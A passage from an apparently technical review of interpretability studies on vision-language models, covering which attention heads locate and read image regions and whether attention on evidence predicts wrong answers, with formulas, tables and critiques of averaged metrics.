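The top 100 heads in the earlier gaze ranking include 23 of the 32 reading heads, none of the 16 language heads, and almost none of the binding heads. Ranking heads by their attention on the described region therefore mostly finds reading heads and misses heads with other roles.

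It also takes more heads to get the same effect when they are ranked by gaze score instead of by patching. Gandikota and colleagues recomputed the gaze score on the letter task so that both rankings came from the same images. Replacing the value vectors of the 32 heads with the highest gaze scores produced the source's letter in 64.8% of cases. Replacing those of the top 100 produced it in 93.4%, about the same as for the 32 heads selected by patching.

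These results come from simple drawings with one letter in each panel. The set of heads that suffices depends on the task. In a version with three-letter words, the researchers again blocked access to the image for everything except the word that names the shape and the 32 reading heads. The model gave the whole word in 16.1% of cases and only its first letter in 79.9%. The heads found the right panel but did not retrieve enough of its contents.

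### Separate heads for locating and recognizing an object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same heads to locate an object and to recognize that it is present. They copied 50 photographs and used software to erase one object from each copy and fill the gap with background. They ran the model on both versions, then patched one head at a time from the run with the object into the run without it.

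To measure the effect, they computed the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower the more probable the model finds that answer. The mediation fraction is the share of the difference between the two runs that one head makes up:

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{base}} - P_{\mathrm{patched}}}{P_{\mathrm{base}} - P_{\mathrm{src}}}$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{src}}$ is the perplexity with the object, $P_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the perplexity without it, and $P_{\mathrm{patched}}$ is the perplexity without it after the head is patched. For example, if erasing the object raises the perplexity from 3 to 9 and patching a head brings it down to 6, the mediation fraction is 0.5. A value near 0 means the head contributes almost nothing, and a negative value means the patch raised the perplexity further.

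For localization, the correct answer was the object's box, and only the numbers in it counted. For recognition, the model had to say whether the object was in the image. In both tasks, a few heads had large values and most had values close to 0.

The top ten heads for the two tasks had two in common in the LLaVA-1.5 models and one in InternVL-3.5. The top 50 had between 15 and 20 in common, while two random sets of 50 would share only about two, so the tasks clearly use some of the same heads. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the heads for the two tasks as largely distinct, which is fair for the strongest ones.

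Localization accuracy fell sharply when the researchers masked the heads most important for localization, and also when they masked those most important for recognition. They conclude that the model first identifies the object and then determines its extent. They measured only localization accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether recognition depends on the localization heads.

### How much looking a right answer needs

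Some questions need only a rough idea of where things are. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used photographs of pairs of objects and asked for each object's bounding box and whether one object was, for example, to the left of the other or behind it. Before the image tokens entered the language model, the researchers replaced those covering one object with an average token that carried no information about the image.

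In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the object's tokens lowered localization accuracy for the object from 84.5% to 19.6%, but lowered accuracy on the spatial relation only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Also replacing a one-token border around the object lowered spatial relation accuracy to 89.7%. The model did not need the object's exact boundary to identify which side it was on.

The model did need information from that part of the image. When Liu and colleagues left the tokens in place but prevented all later tokens from attending to them in every layer, accuracy fell much further on both tasks than when they replaced the tokens with average ones. One possible reason is that average tokens still leave a visible gap where the object was, and the model can use the gap's position. Blocking attention removes that clue too. Masking the heads most important for localization also hurt answers about spatial relations,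 although only two heads were in the top ten for both tasks.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues' results also suggest that models can locate objects using crude information. They shuffled the image tokens within an object's outline, which put parts of a face, for example, in the wrong places. LLaVA-1.5-7B's localization accuracy stayed at 35.3%, and the 13-billion-parameter version dropped only from 47.0% to 45.2%. InternVL-3.5 fell much more, from 72.6% to 37.7%. Shuffling an exit number's tokens would probably make the number unreadable, but LLaVA might still draw a good box around the sign.

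A model can also answer correctly without attending to the object if it can guess from the surroundings. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced all the tokens that covered an object, the three models still listed it in 19% to 33% of cases. Some of these answers may come from traces of the object that the encoder had mixed into neighboring tokens. Letters in random positions are much harder to guess, so when Gandikota and colleagues blocked both routes to the letter, their model gave almost no correct answers. For such questions, the model has to take information from the right region, though not necessarily through any one set of heads.

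None of these experiments shows that attending to the right region is enough to get the right answer. Gandikota and colleagues' model made some errors because it attended to the wrong place. When it had to list the letters in seven matching panels out of ten, it occasionally skipped one. In those cases, its reading heads attended most to the correct next panel 25.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% when it answered correctly.

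The model also made errors when the heads attended to the right place. In an early version of the single-letter task, which used the whole alphabet, the model got 2% of the letters wrong. Most of these answers were letters that did not appear in the image, such as O for Q or A for J. In 97.6% of these errors, the published gaze heads attended most to the correct panel.

That measure of attention is coarse, because each panel covers 144 image tokens and the letter covers only a few of them. The heads could have attended to the correct panel but not to the letter. If they did attend to the letter, the model could have read Q as O because the encoding lost the small stroke that distinguishes them. Lost detail is a less obvious explanation for confusing J and A, which look much less alike.

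## Where the model attends when its answer is wrong

When Gandikota and colleagues' model misread a letter, it usually attended to the correct panel. Researchers have found something similar with ordinary photographs and documents, and several conclude that models can locate the relevant region even when they answer wrongly. Most of the evidence comes from averages over many questions, which do not show how often a model attends to the right region and still answers wrongly.

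### Early evidence from BLIP-2

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering*, found that BLIP-2 answered more questions correctly when it received a crop around the relevant object along with the full image. The crop could have helped by showing the model where to look or by making the details larger. To separate these effects, they also chose crops using the model's own attention. Such a crop adds no outside information about where to look, so if it helps, the model was probably already attending to the right region.

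On TextVQA, BLIP-2 answered 25.9% of the questions correctly without a crop, 37.7% with a crop around the annotated text, and 34.3% with a crop chosen using its own attention. The attention-based crop therefore gave 71% of the improvement from the annotated crop. It also did better than crops from outside tools, the best of which reached 32.3%.

The researchers also show individual cases. Asked "how many times shall we think?" about a picture of a sticky note, BLIP-2 answered "once" instead of "twice", although it attended to the note. When asked for the speed limit at an exit, it answered "no". In that case it did not attend to the sign, and cropping did not help.

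This evidence is indirect, because an overall gain in accuracy does not show how many wrong answers came with attention on the right region. The maps also contained more than attention, because the researchers multiplied each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability of the model's answer. They set negative gradients to zero and filtered out flat areas such as blue sky. A good crop from such a map shows that the model's computation contains information about the location, but the attention weights alone might not have revealed it.

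### Relative attention and the attention ratio

In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured attention on the right region directly. To correct for attention sinks, they ran the model twice on the same image $x$, once with the question $q$ and once with a generic instruction $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." Relative attention is the first map divided by the second, patch by patch:

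$$A_{\mathrm{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

A patch that receives 2% of the attention in both runs gets a value of 1, and one that goes from 0.5% under the generic instruction to 2% under the question gets a value of 4.

The attention ratio compares the evidence box with other parts of the same image. If $B$ is the evidence box and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of all boxes of that size on the image, then

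$$R = \frac{\sum_{j \in B} A_{\mathrm{rel},j}}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{B' \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{j \in B'} A_{\mathrm{rel},j}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence box has the same relative attention as an average box. Comparing boxes of the same size keeps a large evidence box from scoring well just because it covers more patches.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using Markov's inequality to interpret the ratio. At most $1/r$ of a set of non-negative values can be $r$ or more times their average. A ratio of 5 therefore puts the evidence box in the top 20% of boxes, while a ratio of 1.5 guarantees only that it is in the top two thirds.

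The researchers computed the ratio for 4,370 TextVQA questions in four models: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. The average ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers of every model and was similarly high for right and wrong answers. They concluded that the models' trouble with small objects, which they had measured separately, comes mainly from difficulty perceiving details rather than locating the object.

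The result supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. It suggests that the wrong answers often had a cause other than failing to find the region, but it cannot be used to distinguish a failure of encoding from one of copying or readout.

### Attention to evidence, layer by layer

Liu and colleagues, in *Seeing but Not Believing*, made a similar comparison on newer models and more kinds of images. They used four sets of VisualCoT questions, covering text in photographs, scanned documents, receipts and infographics. In each layer, they compared the average attention on evidence tokens with the average on all other image tokens, separately for right and wrong answers. They did not divide the attention by the attention measured under a generic instruction.

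In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on a few regions, usually including the evidence. The deeper layers of all six models in the comparison gave evidence tokens more attention than other image tokens, even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but not believing".

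They illustrate it with three types of error:

- **False rejection:** the model declines to answer although the evidence is in the image. The prompt told the models to decline if they found no relevant evidence, which may have made this error more common.
- **Hallucination:** the model answers with something that is not in the image. In one case, it wrongly connected "logitech" with "nano receiver".
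- **Partly correct answer:** the model gives only some of the right information.

In each example, the attention map averaged over the second half of the layers highlights the evidence. The examples do not show how common each type is.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, found the same pattern when models read long texts rendered as images. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph, a version of the GLM model trained further for this task. In roughly the first half of the layers, the evidence received no more attention than the rest of the page. The evidence's share of attention then rose sharply and stayed high to the last layer. The rise was slightly smaller for wrong answers, most visibly in the two GLM models.

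Neither study shows whether the models found the right text or just text in general. Much of a scanned page is blank, so a model that attended equally to every word would still give the evidence more attention than the average token. Zhang and colleagues' measure has a milder version of this problem. Every TextVQA question requires reading, so a question could draw more attention to all the text in a photograph than an instruction to describe the scene would. A stricter test would compare attention to the evidence box with attention to other text in the same image.

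In a smaller study of counting, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as an animal with an unusual number of legs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often gave the wrong count even though its last layer attended to the right parts. The paper gives examples of this but doesn't report how often it happens. It also takes the attention map from the answer token, which the model processes only after choosing it, so the map may not show where the model attended while choosing.

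### How well the maps match human boxes

Liu and colleagues also tested how well attention separates evidence tokens from other image tokens. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evidence token receives more attention than a randomly chosen token from the rest of the image. Random attention would score 50%. These are the averages over the four sets of questions:

| Model | Earlier half of layers | Later half of layers | Selected layers |
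|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.2 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73.1 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51.3 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 56.5 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 55.4 | 68.1 | 81.2 |

The last column shows results for the full method, which also removes isolated bright patches and smooths the map, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole improvement. The maps worked best on photographs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full method scored 92.2 on TextVQA and 77.9 on infographics.

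Even when the AUROC is high, the brightest part of the map could easily be outside the evidence. Suppose that 6 of an image's 576 tokens are evidence and the AUROC is 90%. On average, 10% of the other 570 tokens, or 57 tokens, still receive more attention than an evidence token.

These scores also combine questions the models answered correctly with questions they got wrong, so they show that attention is a fairly good guide to the evidence overall, but not how good a guide it is when the models answer wrongly.

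### What an average can hide

An average attention ratio well above 1 is compatible with attention missing the evidence most of the time. Suppose the ratio is 5 for 40% of the wrong answers and 0.5 for the other 60%. The average is

$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 2.3$$

although in most cases the evidence box received less attention than an average box.

A confidence interval does not show the problem, because it only measures how precisely the average is estimated. With 2,000 wrong answers distributed this way, the 95% interval would run from about 2.2 to 2.4, even though no single question has a ratio near 2.3.

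Small boxes make this worse because the ratio cannot fall below zero but can reach roughly 200 for a box that covers 0.5% of the image. If one question has a ratio of 100 and 49 questions have a ratio of 0.5, the mean is about 2.5. The median, or the share of questions above a chosen threshold, would avoid this problem.

The same difficulty arises with attention heads. Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues average over the heads in a layer before comparing right and wrong answers. Suppose a layer has 32 heads that all give the image the same total attention, and a box covers 1% of the image. If one head put 60% of its image attention in the box and the other 31 spread theirs evenly over the image, the average share in the box would be 2.8%, the same as if every head put 2.8% there.

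An averaged attention map could look correct when heads like Gandikota and colleagues' binding heads attend to the right region, even if the reading heads do not.

Kang and colleagues study localization heads rather than averaging over all heads, but they do not examine where those heads attend when the model answers wrongly.

### Attention sinks and small baselines

Attention sinks can make a model seem to miss a region that it found. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied sinks among image tokens in *See What You Are Told*, a separate paper from the one on localization heads. They found that some of the same patches drew heavy attention whether the text token was "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches were in the background.

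The sinks had extreme values in a few fixed dimensions of their vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same ones that are extreme in the token that marks the beginning of the text, a well-known sink in language models. With $D_{\mathrm{sink}}$ for this set of dimensions, the researchers score a token's vector $x$ of length $D$ by

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\mathrm{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

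and count the token as a sink if the score is at least 20. The denominator is the typical size of the vector's entries, so a sink has an entry at least 20 times that size.

Performance hardly changed when the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to the image sinks, but it fell substantially when they blocked the same number of random image tokens instead. Despite their large attention weights, the sinks also added much less to the text tokens' vectors than other image tokens did.

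Suppose a sink takes 60% of the image attention, and an evidence box covering 4% of the image receives 4%. The model then seems to attend to the box no more than its size would predict. With the sink excluded, the box receives 10% of the remaining attention, about 2.5 times its share of the image. A sink inside the box would cause the opposite error, because attention to an uninformative patch would be counted as attention to the evidence.

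Sinks distort some measures more than others. AUROC uses only the order of the tokens, so one sink counts as a single token ranked too high, however much attention it draws. Relative attention cancels a sink that receives the same weight under both instructions. *See What You Are Told* scores each head by the share of its image attention that goes to tokens other than sinks. Heads with a high share tended to focus on the objects mentioned in the text, while those with a low share had vague or scattered attention maps.

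Division has its own drawback, because it can give a huge value to a patch that gets almost no attention under the generic instruction. Suppose four evidence patches each receive 1% of the attention under the question and 0.5% under the generic instruction. Each has a relative attention of 2, for a total of 8. A patch of sky that receives 0.02% under the question and 0.001% under the generic instruction has a relative attention of 20, more than the whole evidence box, although under the question it receives a fiftieth of the attention that each evidence patch does.

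Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R3Sieve*, tested four ways of treating Qwen3-VL-4B's attention maps on V*. They left the map uncorrected, subtracted the generic map, divided by the generic map, or removed every spatial pattern found in the generic prompt's attention. They then used each resulting map to choose crops of the same total area. Removing every pattern gave crops that covered the target objects best and led to the most correct answers at every crop size they tested. They infer that attention unrelated to the question follows several patterns, which a single averaged baseline does not fully remove.

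### Choosing layers with labeled data

How well a model appears to attend to the right image region also depends on which layers are examined. Liu and colleagues ranked layers by AUROC on 100 TextVQA questions with annotated boxes and kept the top 10%. The best layers differed between model families. They were layers 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and layers 18, 22 and 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the Gemma models, the best layers appeared at intervals through the network.

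Using human boxes to choose layers is a reasonable way to extract a good map, but it shows only that some part of the model has found the evidence. The answer may depend more on other layers. This objection applies less to Zhang and colleagues' result because they show the attention ratio for every layer and find it above 1 in most of them.

### How often attention covers the evidence in wrong answers

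A few studies count individual wrong answers. Cao and colleagues did so for four models on V*. They averaged each layer's heads and took the attention from the last token of the prompt. They counted a target as covered in a layer if it met three conditions:

- The 10% of image cells with the most attention covered at least half of the target's box.
- The average attention inside the box was at least twice the average for the image.
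- The image as a whole received at least 1% of the attention.

Some questions ask about two objects. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in which attention covered every annotated target, first allowing different layers to cover different targets and then requiring one layer to cover them all.

| Model | Wrong answers | Covered across layers (%) | Covered in one layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
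| Qwen3-VL-4B | 35 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33 | 93.9 | 90.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 52 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51 | 80.4 | 78.4 |

The rates were lower for questions about how two objects relate in space. When both objects had annotated boxes, one layer covered both in 60% to 77% of the wrong answers.

These figures are the most direct evidence for the claim that models attend to the right place when they answer wrongly, but the test is lenient. Each model has 36 layers, and success in any one of them is enough. If each layer had a 5% chance of covering a small target by luck, and the layers were independent, at least one would do so in 84% of cases. Real layers are not independent, so luck probably explains less than this. But without the same count for boxes placed elsewhere in the image, it is hard to tell how much of the 80% to 94% reflects real targeting.

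Another experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that the region had some influence on wrong answers. In 115 questions about objects' attributes, they covered the target with gray and compared this with covering an area of the same size elsewhere. They measured the margin, which is the correct option's score minus the highest score among the other options. Covering the target reduced the margin by 13.32 more than covering the other area did. For the 15 questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had originally answered wrongly, the extra reduction was only 1.47 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.38), so the target still favored the right answer, but much more weakly.

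*Look at Where You Think* measures attention at the end of the question in the four heads of Qwen3.5-4B that rank highest for attending to evidence boxes. The score is the share of image attention inside the box divided by the box's share of the image tokens, so evenly spread attention would score 1. On V*, the score was above 1 for 80% of the 162 correct answers and 55% of the 29 wrong ones.

This suggests that the heads often attend to the right region when the answer is wrong, but far from always. With only 29 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 72%. The threshold is also low. The median score for wrong answers was 1.44, so a box covering 1% of the image would receive only 1.44% of the heads' image attention in the median case.

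Qwen3.5-4B also reasons at length before it answers, so its heads can find the evidence after the question ends. In a separate test, the researchers measured the model's attention during reasoning to the evidence and to a background area of the same size. The evidence received 71% of the two areas' combined attention in the first tenth of the reasoning and 61% in the last tenth. The decline was similar in correct and incorrect attempts.

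Models that answer directly do not have this complication. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, five localization heads put an average of 22.1% of their image attention on the evidence when the answer was right and 11.0% when it was wrong. The evidence boxes in V* cover less than 1% of this model's image tokens on average, so the evidence still received more than its share of attention when the answer was wrong, though only about half as much as when it was right. These figures are averages too, so they could combine cases where the heads clearly found the evidence with cases where they missed it completely.

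A stricter standard gives a much lower rate. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers on a hard version of POPE. In about 15% of them, attention formed a single tight cluster on the relevant object. For example, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. This rate understates how often the model found an object that was there, because some POPE questions ask about objects that aren't in the image.

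Visual puzzles show a different pattern. *Mind's Eye* (2026) tests models on puzzles whose answer options are part of the image. Over 200 puzzles, the model under study attended more to the correct option than to the others when it answered correctly, with average scores of 0.24 and 0.16, but showed no such preference when it answered wrongly. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a question about an exit sign specifies what to look for before the model has read the number, whereas the model has to solve at least part of a puzzle before it has a reason to favor the right region.

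## Whether attention can tell right answers from wrong ones

If a model attends to the right region whether or not it answers correctly, its attention maps should be little help in predicting which answers are wrong. Some studies find that they are no help, while others find a large difference in attention between right and wrong answers. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the researchers measured the shape of the map, the amount of attention on the image, or the attention on the evidence.

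### Sharp maps and correct answers

A heat map with one bright, compact spot can look like a sign that the answer is reliable. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues tested this idea in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens to get one map per layer, then described its shape with two numbers:

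- **Entropy over patches** is $H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$, where $m_s$ is the share of the image attention on patch $s$. It is 0 if one patch gets all the attention, and about 6.4 if LLaVA-1.5 spreads it evenly over 576 patches. The paper calls this spatial entropy, but unlike Kang and colleagues' measure, it ignores which patches touch.
- **The number of secondary clusters** is the number of separate bright areas minus one, counting only the most-attended patches. A map with a single bright spot scores 0.

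Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy (95% interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the number of secondary clusters (−0.034 to 0.036). Neither correlation differs detectably from zero. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports the same correlations from the same number of questions, so it does not look like independent confirmation.

A correlation over a mixed set of questions could hide opposite effects in different tasks, so the results on POPE alone are stronger evidence. The table gives them as AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

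| Predictor of correctness | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Classifier trained on the full attention maps | 0.725 | – | – |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

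The classifier in the third row used the attention weight on every patch in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, 18,432 numbers in total. Its score of 0.725 shows that the attention maps contain some information about correctness that the two shape measures miss. But its input included neither the image nor the object's box, so it could not directly determine whether the attention was on the object.

The probe in the last row reads the model's internal vectors and reached 0.956 with a single layer. The choice of layer matters, since a linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored only 0.620.

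Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma, so the models use information from the regions they attend to. Hiding 30% of patches at random might also lower accuracy, so the choice of patches may not explain the whole loss.

### Sharp is not the same as on target

Neither shape measure uses the location of the evidence region, so both share a weakness of Kang and colleagues' spatial entropy, which gives a tight cluster the same score on the wrong object as on the right one. The correlations are therefore evidence against the idea that sharp attention indicates a reliable answer, but they do not test whether attention on the evidence region indicates one.

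In one of the paper's examples, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar and answered "No", although the dog was wearing one. The model's attention formed a single cluster on the dog, and its entropy was among the lowest 15%. The attention was sharp and on the right animal, but the evidence for the answer was the collar, which takes up only a small part of the dog.

The best shape for an attention map also depends on the question. When LLaVA-1.5 had to count three baseball players, its attention correctly formed three clusters, but the model answered "Four". In about 22% of the correct answers that Mann and colleagues examined, attention was scattered, mostly because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

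In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5's attention was more concentrated for simple pictures of two objects than for ordinary photographs. They attribute this to the number of objects and conclude that concentration does not reliably indicate how familiar an image is to the model.

Sharpness may still help tell right answers from wrong ones within a single task. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) links scattered attention to worse performance by Qwen2.5-VL-3B on TextVQA, where the evidence is usually one piece of text. It also finds that attention is more scattered in visually complex scenes. Text in these scenes may be harder to read, so visual complexity could cause both the scattered attention and the errors.

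### Attention on the evidence when models read text

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, directly measured where attention goes. They used 1,450 TextVQA questions with annotated boxes and took the attention from the last token of each question. They scored each head by dividing the evidence's share of the image attention by its share of the image tokens, which is equivalent to the score in *Look at Where You Think*.

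The researchers averaged this ratio over the heads in each layer and plotted it separately for right and wrong answers. They report that it was higher for right answers in every model and layer. However, they show the gap only as curves, without giving its size in numbers or testing how well the ratio would distinguish individual right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear how useful it would be for predicting errors.

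Zhang and colleagues used the same dataset and found similarly high attention ratios for right and wrong answers. Both results can be true, because each ratio is the attention under the question divided by the attention under a generic instruction.

Suppose two signs each cover 1% of their image. One has large letters and gets 4% of the image attention with the question and 2% with the generic instruction. The other has faint letters and gets 1% and 0.5%. Peng and colleagues' measure gives the first sign a score of 4 and the second a score of 1. Dividing each sign's attention with the question by its attention with the generic instruction gives both a score of 2. If models answer more questions correctly about text that stands out, Peng and colleagues' measure will show a gap between right and wrong answers, but the ratio to the generic instruction may not.

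The studies also differ in their models and in the token from which they measured attention, so this is only one possible explanation. But it gives a reason to doubt that the gap in attention causes wrong answers. Clear letters may be easier both to find and to read, so a model that failed only because the letters were too coarse could also have put less attention on the evidence.

Peng and colleagues also found that asking the models to reason step by step lowered both the ratio and the accuracy, compared with asking for a direct answer. A prompt that guided the models toward the relevant region raised both. This is better evidence that attention matters than a comparison of right and wrong answers, since the images and questions stayed the same. But a prompt changes more than attention, so the change in accuracy may have other causes. The measurement also comes from the end of the question,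 before the model has written any reasoning, so it does not show attention drifting as the reasoning gets longer.

### Averages over heads

Because layer averages can hide what individual heads do, Peng and colleagues also looked for the heads that read the image. They took the half of the heads with the most image attention and chose those with the lowest entropy relative to that attention. These heads put more of their attention on the evidence than the average head in their layer.

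They then blocked these heads from the image tokens and measured accuracy on TextVQA, in percent:

| Model | No masking | Random heads | Heads with the least image attention | Chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 87.6 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.4 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 42.3 |

The intervention was large, blocking about a third of the heads in each layer, but blocking the same number of random heads did little harm. The gap between right and wrong answers could be larger in the chosen heads than in the layer averages.

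This does not conflict with Mann and colleagues' result. As with Kang and colleagues' localization heads, low entropy can help find useful heads even though the attention in any one map may cluster tightly on the wrong object.

### A large difference on spatial relations

The clearest difference between right and wrong answers comes from questions such as "Where is the beer bottle in relation to the armchair?" Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 such questions with the options left, right, on and under. They used an object detector, YOLO, to draw boxes around the relevant objects, and scored each answer by how closely the attention map matched the boxes. The table gives the AUROC of this score as a predictor of correctness, for two sets of simple pictures:

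| Layer | One large and one small object | Two small objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.424 |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.804 |
| 12 | 0.646 | 0.387 |
| 13 | 0.830 | 0.827 |
| 17 | 0.948 | 0.854 |
| 24 | 0.936 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.766 | 0.794 |

In the first set, the match between attention and objects at layer 17 separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly. In the second set, wrong answers tend to have the better match at layer 12. A study of only one layer could therefore reach either conclusion.

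In the researchers' examples of wrong answers, the model put too little attention on the right object or attended to something irrelevant. These are failures to find the region, unlike the misread letters in Gandikota and colleagues' experiments.

However, the high AUROC may partly reflect the type of question. LLaVA-1.5 answered 60.3% of the questions in the first set correctly, but it never got all four relations right for the same two objects. It did better on "left" and "right" than on "on" and "under". Objects side by side also have different boxes from objects on top of each other, so the match between boxes and attention could differ between the two layouts whether or not the answer is right. That match would then predict correctness by separating easy relations from hard ones. Comparing right and wrong answers within each relation would show how much of the effect remains.

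The AUROC was modest on ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues blame this largely on the detector, which missed some objects and drew boxes that were too large around others. In one photograph it found two women when the question was about one. These errors would make any real relationship between attention and correctness look weaker, but attention may also be less informative in cluttered scenes.

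To test whether the distribution of attention affects the answer, the researchers multiplied the attention scores of all image tokens by a constant before the softmax. A constant above 1 sharpens the attention map, and one below 1 smooths it. Sharpening helped on photographs, while smoothing usually helped on the simple pictures. Smoothing the map when the model was unsure and sharpening it when the model was confident raised accuracy on the first set from 60.3% to 84.9%.

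These gains show that changing attention can correct such answers, and that sharper attention is not always better. But the gains depended on tuning the method to each set of images. With one setting for all sets, accuracy on the first set stayed at 60.3%. The method also changes how the model divides attention between image and text, so the shape of the attention map may not explain the whole gain.

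### The amount of attention on the image

Some studies measure how much attention the whole image receives. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, image tokens made up about 90% of the input but received only about 10% of the attention. Yet total attention to the image predicted correctness less well than the model's confidence did. Increasing attention to every image token also lowered accuracy on both sets of simple pictures.

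For models that reason before answering, the result also depends on when researchers measure attention. Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, tracked image attention in three such models on 900 questions. On HallusionBench, which includes deliberately altered images, attention to the image was lower throughout the reasoning for wrong answers than for right ones. On MathVista's math problems, it started higher for wrong answers but fell below the level for right answers partway through. Averaging over the whole process could hide this reversal.

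The best layers for locating evidence also varied between models. They were the first six in the two Qwen3-VL models and layers 15 to 20 in GLM-4.6V-Flash. Liu and colleagues found that the best layers in the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B were much deeper, so even models from the same family need separate checks.

### When the question is whether an object is there

Attention on the object seems less informative when a model only has to say whether the object is present. In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared attention on the object when a model correctly answered "Yes" and when it wrongly answered "No", using 300 examples for each of four models. They found no pattern stable enough across models and types of decision to guide corrections.

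Their main experiment suggests another reason for caution. They altered the visual information by the same amount at each layer in turn and measured the effect on yes-or-no answers. The effect stayed small from layer 12 of 32 onward in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and layer 18 of 36 in InternVL3.5-8B. In one example, LLaVA and InternVL still attended near a bowl in much later layers.

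A late-layer attention map focused on the right image region may therefore have little influence on such an answer. This may not hold for other tasks or other kinds of alteration. For example, Gandikota and colleagues' reading heads retrieved letters in layers 19 to 34 of Qwen3-VL-8B.

*PSF-Med* (2026) asked models the same question about a medical image in different words and compared their attention with boxes drawn by radiologists. Models put 41% less attention on the boxed region when they changed their answer than when they kept it. This doesn't show whether attention differs between right and wrong answers, since a model can be consistently wrong.

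### Less attention than right answers, but more than chance

Wrong answers can come with less attention on the evidence than right ones and still with more than chance would give. The V* percentages from *Look at Where You Think*, converted to numbers of answers, are an example:

| Attention on the evidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than its share | 130 | 16 | 89% |
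| No more than its share | 32 | 13 | 71% |

Most wrong answers came with extra attention on the evidence, but right answers came with it more often. The presence or absence of this extra attention predicts whether an answer is right with an AUROC of only about 0.63. A finer measure might do better.

The 32 right answers without extra attention on the evidence are also unsurprising. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) found that accurate attention was associated with better performance in earlier models, but that a model could also use biases in the data to answer correctly without attending to the right region.

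Attention on the evidence can predict many of a model's errors if the model often fails to find the right region, but few if most errors come from encoding, copying or readout. Increasing attention also helps less when the image tokens lack the needed detail. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues increased attention to the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often when a probe had detected the relevant information in the image tokens as when it had not.

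## Details too small for the model to make out

When a model attends to the right image region but still answers wrongly, the simpler explanation is that the image tokens lack the detail needed to answer the question.

### How few patches a small word fills

A six-letter word that is three times as wide as it is tall and covers 0.5% of an average TextVQA photograph measures about 108 by 36 pixels, which is easy to read. After the photograph is resized for LLaVA-1.5, the word measures about 38 by 13 pixels, equal in area to two and a half of the grid's 576 patches. Each letter is then about 6 pixels wide, less than half the width of a patch, so the vector for one patch has to encode two or more letters in the right order.

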